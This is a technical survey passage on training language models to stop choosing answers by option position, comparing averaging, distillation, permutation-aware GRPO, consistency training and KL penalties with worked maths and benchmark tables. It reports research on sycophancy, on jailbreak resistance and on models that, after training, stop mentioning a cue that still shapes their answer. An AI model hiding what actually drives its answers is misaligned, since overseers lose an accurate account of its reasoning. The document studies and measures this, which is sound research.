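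Using fewer orderings may save more compute. A question with $n$ options has $n$ rotations, which together put each option in each position exactly once. For QASC's eight options, eight rotations would balance the positions using a third of the compute that 24 random orderings need.

### Training one model to reproduce the average

In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) run the extra orderings during training instead. A large teacher model supplies debiased answers, and a compact student learns to reproduce them without the teacher's repeated passes. They report that such students can outperform their larger, biased teachers.

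When the target is the averaged distribution $q$, a student with answer distribution $p$ can minimize

$$-\sum_i q_i\log p_i = H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The student can't change $q$, so the loss is lowest only when $p$ equals $q$ in every ordering. The mean in Guda and colleagues' loss comes from the model being trained and changes with it, so all the distributions can drift towards uniform together.

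This loss opposes collapse more strongly when the target $q$ is more confident, because a uniform student's loss exceeds the minimum by $\log n-H(q)$. In the example, the average gives X a probability of 0.611, and the excess is only 0.025. If the target were the repaired model's probability of 0.731, the excess would be 0.111.

The average is therefore too flat, at least in the simple model of content scores and position offsets. Averaging probabilities treats the conflict between orderings as if it were doubt about the content. Averaging their logarithms avoids this:

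$$\tilde P(o_i)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi\log P_\pi(o_i)\right).$$

Over all orderings, the position offsets add the same amount to every content's logit, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. In the example, X's logit advantages of 3 and −1 average to 1, which equals the content gap. Ok and colleagues used a similar method, multiplying the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse. The drawback is that a probability near zero in one ordering can nearly eliminate an option that does well in the others.

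Another remedy is to sharpen the ordinary average by raising each probability to an exponent and rescaling, but no single exponent suits every question. With two options, sharpening multiplies the logit gap by the exponent. An exponent of about 2.2 would restore X from 0.611 to 0.731. But if the position gap had been zero, the average would already have been 0.731, and the same exponent would raise it to 0.90.

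Sharpening never changes which option leads, so the student learns the average's wrong answers along with its right ones. But sharpening widens a content gap of 0.01 between two equally good options only to a fixed point of 0.022, whereas an entropy penalty keeps widening it. The exception is a student trained with a target of 1 for the leading option and 0 for the rest. Its loss keeps falling until the student is certain of that option, whether or not it is right.

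### Rewarding answers that are right in every order

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues object that supervised methods like these treat each ordering as a separate example to imitate. They propose permutation-aware GRPO, which builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

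The main reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with small adjustments for format and length. The method changes GRPO in two ways:

- **Cross-permutation advantage.** It compares each response with the responses to all orderings of the question. If $r$ is a response's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over that whole group, the response's advantage is approximately $(r-\mu)/\sigma$.
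- **Consistency reward.** When the model judges a pair of responses, each sampled verdict gets +1 if its counterpart in the other order chose the same content and −1 otherwise. For four-option questions, the method uses the four rotations and one reversal, and an answer gets +1 if it matches the single most common choice in the group.

Suppose a judge picks slot A in every sample, so all its verdicts are right in one order and wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO compares verdicts only within an order, where they all have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update. With the cross-permutation advantage, the right verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training then makes A less likely in the order where A is wrong.

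Leaving aside format and length, these are the combined rewards for a verdict when the consistency reward has its default weight of 1:

| Verdict in this order | Verdict in the other order | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2 |
| right | wrong | 0 |
| wrong | right | −2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |

A model can't answer "half A, half B" here, because each sample names one option. Its indecision shows up as wrong answers and disagreements. If it gives the right option probability $p$ in both orders, its expected reward is

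$$(2p-1)+(2p-1)^2 .$$

This is 0 for a uniform model, 0.68 at a probability of 0.731 and 2 for a model that is always right. The entropy penalty has no gradient at the uniform distribution, but the expected reward still rises there with the probability of the right answer, because the labels specify which answer is right.

A model that is always wrong also gets 0, because its reward for agreeing cancels its penalty for being wrong. When the verdict in the other order is wrong, a right verdict gets $1-\lambda$ and a wrong one gets $\lambda-1$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the consistency reward. The two are equal at a weight of 1, and the wrong verdict gets more at a weight of 2. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 increased consistency from 86.4% to 88.6% and lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.5%. These differences are small but fit this reasoning.

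The researchers also trained Llama with each change separately. These are its results on MT-Bench, in percent:

| Training | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 59.6 | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| None, written reasoning | 68.7 | 68.2 | 58.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7 | 80.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO with consistency reward | 75.2 | 83.1 | 66.5 |
| GRPO with cross-permutation advantage | 76.6 | 84.2 | 67.8 |
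| Both changes, written reasoning | 77.6 | 88.0 | 71.7 |
| Both changes, direct answers | 75.1 | 85.5 | 69.3 |

The main comparison, a rise in consistency from 25.2% to 88.0%, is between direct answers before training and written reasoning after it. Reasoning alone brings the untrained model to 68.2%. Training adds about 20 points if the model reasons both before and after it, and 60 if it answers directly both times. Ordinary GRPO already reaches 80.6% without any reward for consistency, since a model that is right in both orders is also consistent. Together, the two changes add another 7.4 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains.

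The improvement over ordinary GRPO varies widely elsewhere. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's most common choice was right on 92.6% of questions, up only slightly from 91.5%. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B's most common choice was right on 56.7%, up from 43.8%. On JudgeBench, Llama still reversed its verdict on about 42% of pairs.

The effect of the training is also partly specific to its format. On PreferenceBench, the trained Llama was 87.2% consistent when contents moved under fixed letters, but only 62.8% consistent when just the letters changed and 66.9% when just the order changed. A test that only reorders contents under A, B, C and D would miss these lower scores.

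The method samples a group of responses for every ordering, so it takes far more computation than training on PBM. Using all 24 orderings instead of five took nearly five times as much computation and raised Llama's score on TinyMMLU from 75% to 77%, or two more correct answers out of 100.

Labels also don't ensure calibration. If the evidence gives X a 60% chance of being right, a model that picks X with probability $p$ has an expected correctness reward of $0.2(2p-1)$, which is highest when it always picks X. Pres and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning worsened models' calibration.

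### Using the model's own answer as a fixed target

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT; Chua and colleagues) doesn't need labels or an average. Researchers record a model's answer to a plain prompt, then train the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer.

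BCT made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash resist the user's suggestion more often, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. For the two 27-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose by about two standard errors. Training on answers from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo generally worked less well than training on the model's own answers. Activation consistency training reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT, raising the rate of resisting on Gemma 2 2B from 49% to 64%.

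The model can't lower this loss by becoming undecided, because the recorded answer doesn't change during training. A uniform distribution over four options has a loss of 1.386 whichever option was recorded. Matching the recorded answers on average preserves the model's original confidence if they are random samples from the model, but training raises that confidence if they are always its most probable answers. Irpan and colleagues noticed, however, that BCT seemed to make responses to harmful requests less varied, perhaps because it trains on specific wording.

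When the model's answer to the plain prompt is wrong, BCT's use of fixed answers trains the model to repeat that error despite any cue. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behavior on plain prompts, and in their experiments on harmful requests they kept only prompts that the model had originally refused. Africa and Mani's models didn't meet that assumption because they misbehaved from the start.

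Option order poses a further difficulty because no ordering is the plain one. In the two-option example, the recorded answer would usually be X if X came first and Y if Y came first. Training on that answer would teach the model to choose the same option in either order, even though it had usually chosen that option for its position. Where averaging over orderings raises accuracy a lot, as it did on QASC, the averaged predictions would be much better targets, but training on them would be distillation again.

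A fixed reference can also come from inside the network. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) train a model to match the attention patterns or intermediate-layer activity of the original model, which they restore by switching off the LoRA matrices. Both versions reduced sycophancy more than BCT on average over five models.

### Matching rates instead of whole answers

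BCT trains on whole responses, so it can also teach a model not to mention a cue that still influences it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, therefore reward only how often the model picks the cued option. Let $p_x$ be that rate with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it. A response to the cued prompt gets

$$r=-(p_x-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p_x),$$

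where $T$ is 1 if the response picks the cued option and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Once the rates match, all rewards are zero.

Imran and colleagues trained two models to resist an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on five other kinds of cue. For Llama-3.1-8B, rate matching reduced cue following on these as much as BCT did. For GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching reduced average cue following. BCT also made both models less likely to mention the cue when it had changed their answer, while rate matching largely avoided this. Rate matching worked with as few as 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each of the two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses for 64 questions.

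Unlike BCT's recorded answers, the reference rate can change during training. A model that guessed uniformly with and without the cue would have matching rates, so the reward doesn't rule out collapse. It also doesn't rule out a habit of favoring one letter, since a model that always answers D seems to resist every cue that names another letter. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, trained this way, ended up answering D on 54% of questions without a cue. Reducing the model's cue following had apparently strengthened its bias toward D.

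Their main finding, from October 2026, is that consistency training doesn't teach models when a cue is right. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, rate matching, and the methods that match activations and attention. On questions the models got wrong without help, cues to the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues to another wrong answer. Using the correct labels to choose BCT's targets mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of cue and didn't solve the problem.

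This matters less for option order. A user's suggestion is sometimes right, but an option's position is no evidence about its content if the order is random, so the model should ignore it completely. Their results on cue placement are more worrying here. Training put every cue before the question, and the effect was usually much smaller for cues placed after the options. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, the activation and attention methods removed less than a tenth of cue following. Like the drop on PreferenceBench, this suggests testing a debiased model on prompt layouts absent from its training.

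### Staying close to the original model

Pres and colleagues' suggestion of limiting drift usually takes the form of a KL penalty. Let $P^0_\pi$ be the original model's answer distribution in ordering $\pi$. Training then minimizes the bias loss plus

$$\beta\,\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi \mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P^0_\pi),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

With two options, let $g$ be the logit gap in one ordering, $g_0$ the original gap, and $p$ the current probability of the option that $g$ favors. The slope of the KL divergence is

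$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dg}=(g-g_0)\,p(1-p).$$

The KL penalty pulls the gap back to $g_0$ whether it has grown or shrunk, so it preserves the original level of confidence, whereas the entropy penalty keeps raising confidence. At the uniform distribution, the entropy penalty has no effect, but the KL penalty still pulls towards the answer the original model preferred.

Even though the original model is biased, the consistent model closest to it in the example is unbiased. The original model's logit gaps are 3 in one order and −1 in the other. A consistent model must use the same gap for both orders, and the KL penalty is lowest when that gap is the mean of 3 and −1, which is 1 and equals the content gap. The table compares consistent models on both penalties.

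| Consistent model | Mean KL from the original | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.488 | 0.693 |
| 73% on X (repaired) | 0.368 | 0.582 |
| 99% on X | 0.635 | 0.056 |
| 99% on Y | 1.615 | 0.056 |

The KL penalty is lowest for the repaired model. It also favors X over Y, which entropy can't distinguish.

Some position bias remains when training balances the two terms. With raw PBM, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the content gap held at 1, the position gap would shrink from 2 to about 0.4 and stop there. X would be the more probable answer in both orders, but its probability would differ between them. A smaller $\beta$ would leave less bias but also give less protection against flattening.

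The KL penalty would also help a network that can only scale all its logits together. Such a network may stay at the uniform distribution with an entropy penalty of weight 0.1, but with a KL penalty of the same weight, its logits would settle at about a fifth of their original size. That avoids complete collapse, but the model would still choose by position.

These predictions come from the two-option model, and none of these papers tests PBM with a KL penalty. Imran and colleagues use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, as do Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, but in both cases it covers whole responses instead of only the option letters. The ablations by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues don't vary the penalty. A KL penalty also can't correct the original model's knowledge, so if that model was overconfident or preferred the wrong content, the penalty helps keep it that way.

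### Labels, computation and remaining failures

| Method | What opposes uniform answers | Needs correct answers | Computation | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over orderings | no training takes place | no | several orderings for every question answered | wrong averages, too little confidence |
| Distilling the average | fixed averaged target | no | several orderings per training question, then one pass | the average's errors, with too little or too much confidence |
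| Permutation-aware GRPO | reward for right answers | yes | many sampled responses to two or five orderings in training | overconfidence, weaker results in new formats |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | fixed answer to a plain prompt | no, but needs good plain answers | one recorded answer per training question | original errors, resistance to correct cues |
| Rate matching | only the KL penalty | no, but must identify the cued option | 256 sampled responses per training question | possible letter habits, resistance to correct cues |
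| PBM with a KL penalty | distance from the original model | no | several orderings per training question, through two models | original errors, some position bias |
| PBM with an entropy penalty | cost of indecision | no | several orderings per training question | confident errors, no limit on confidence |
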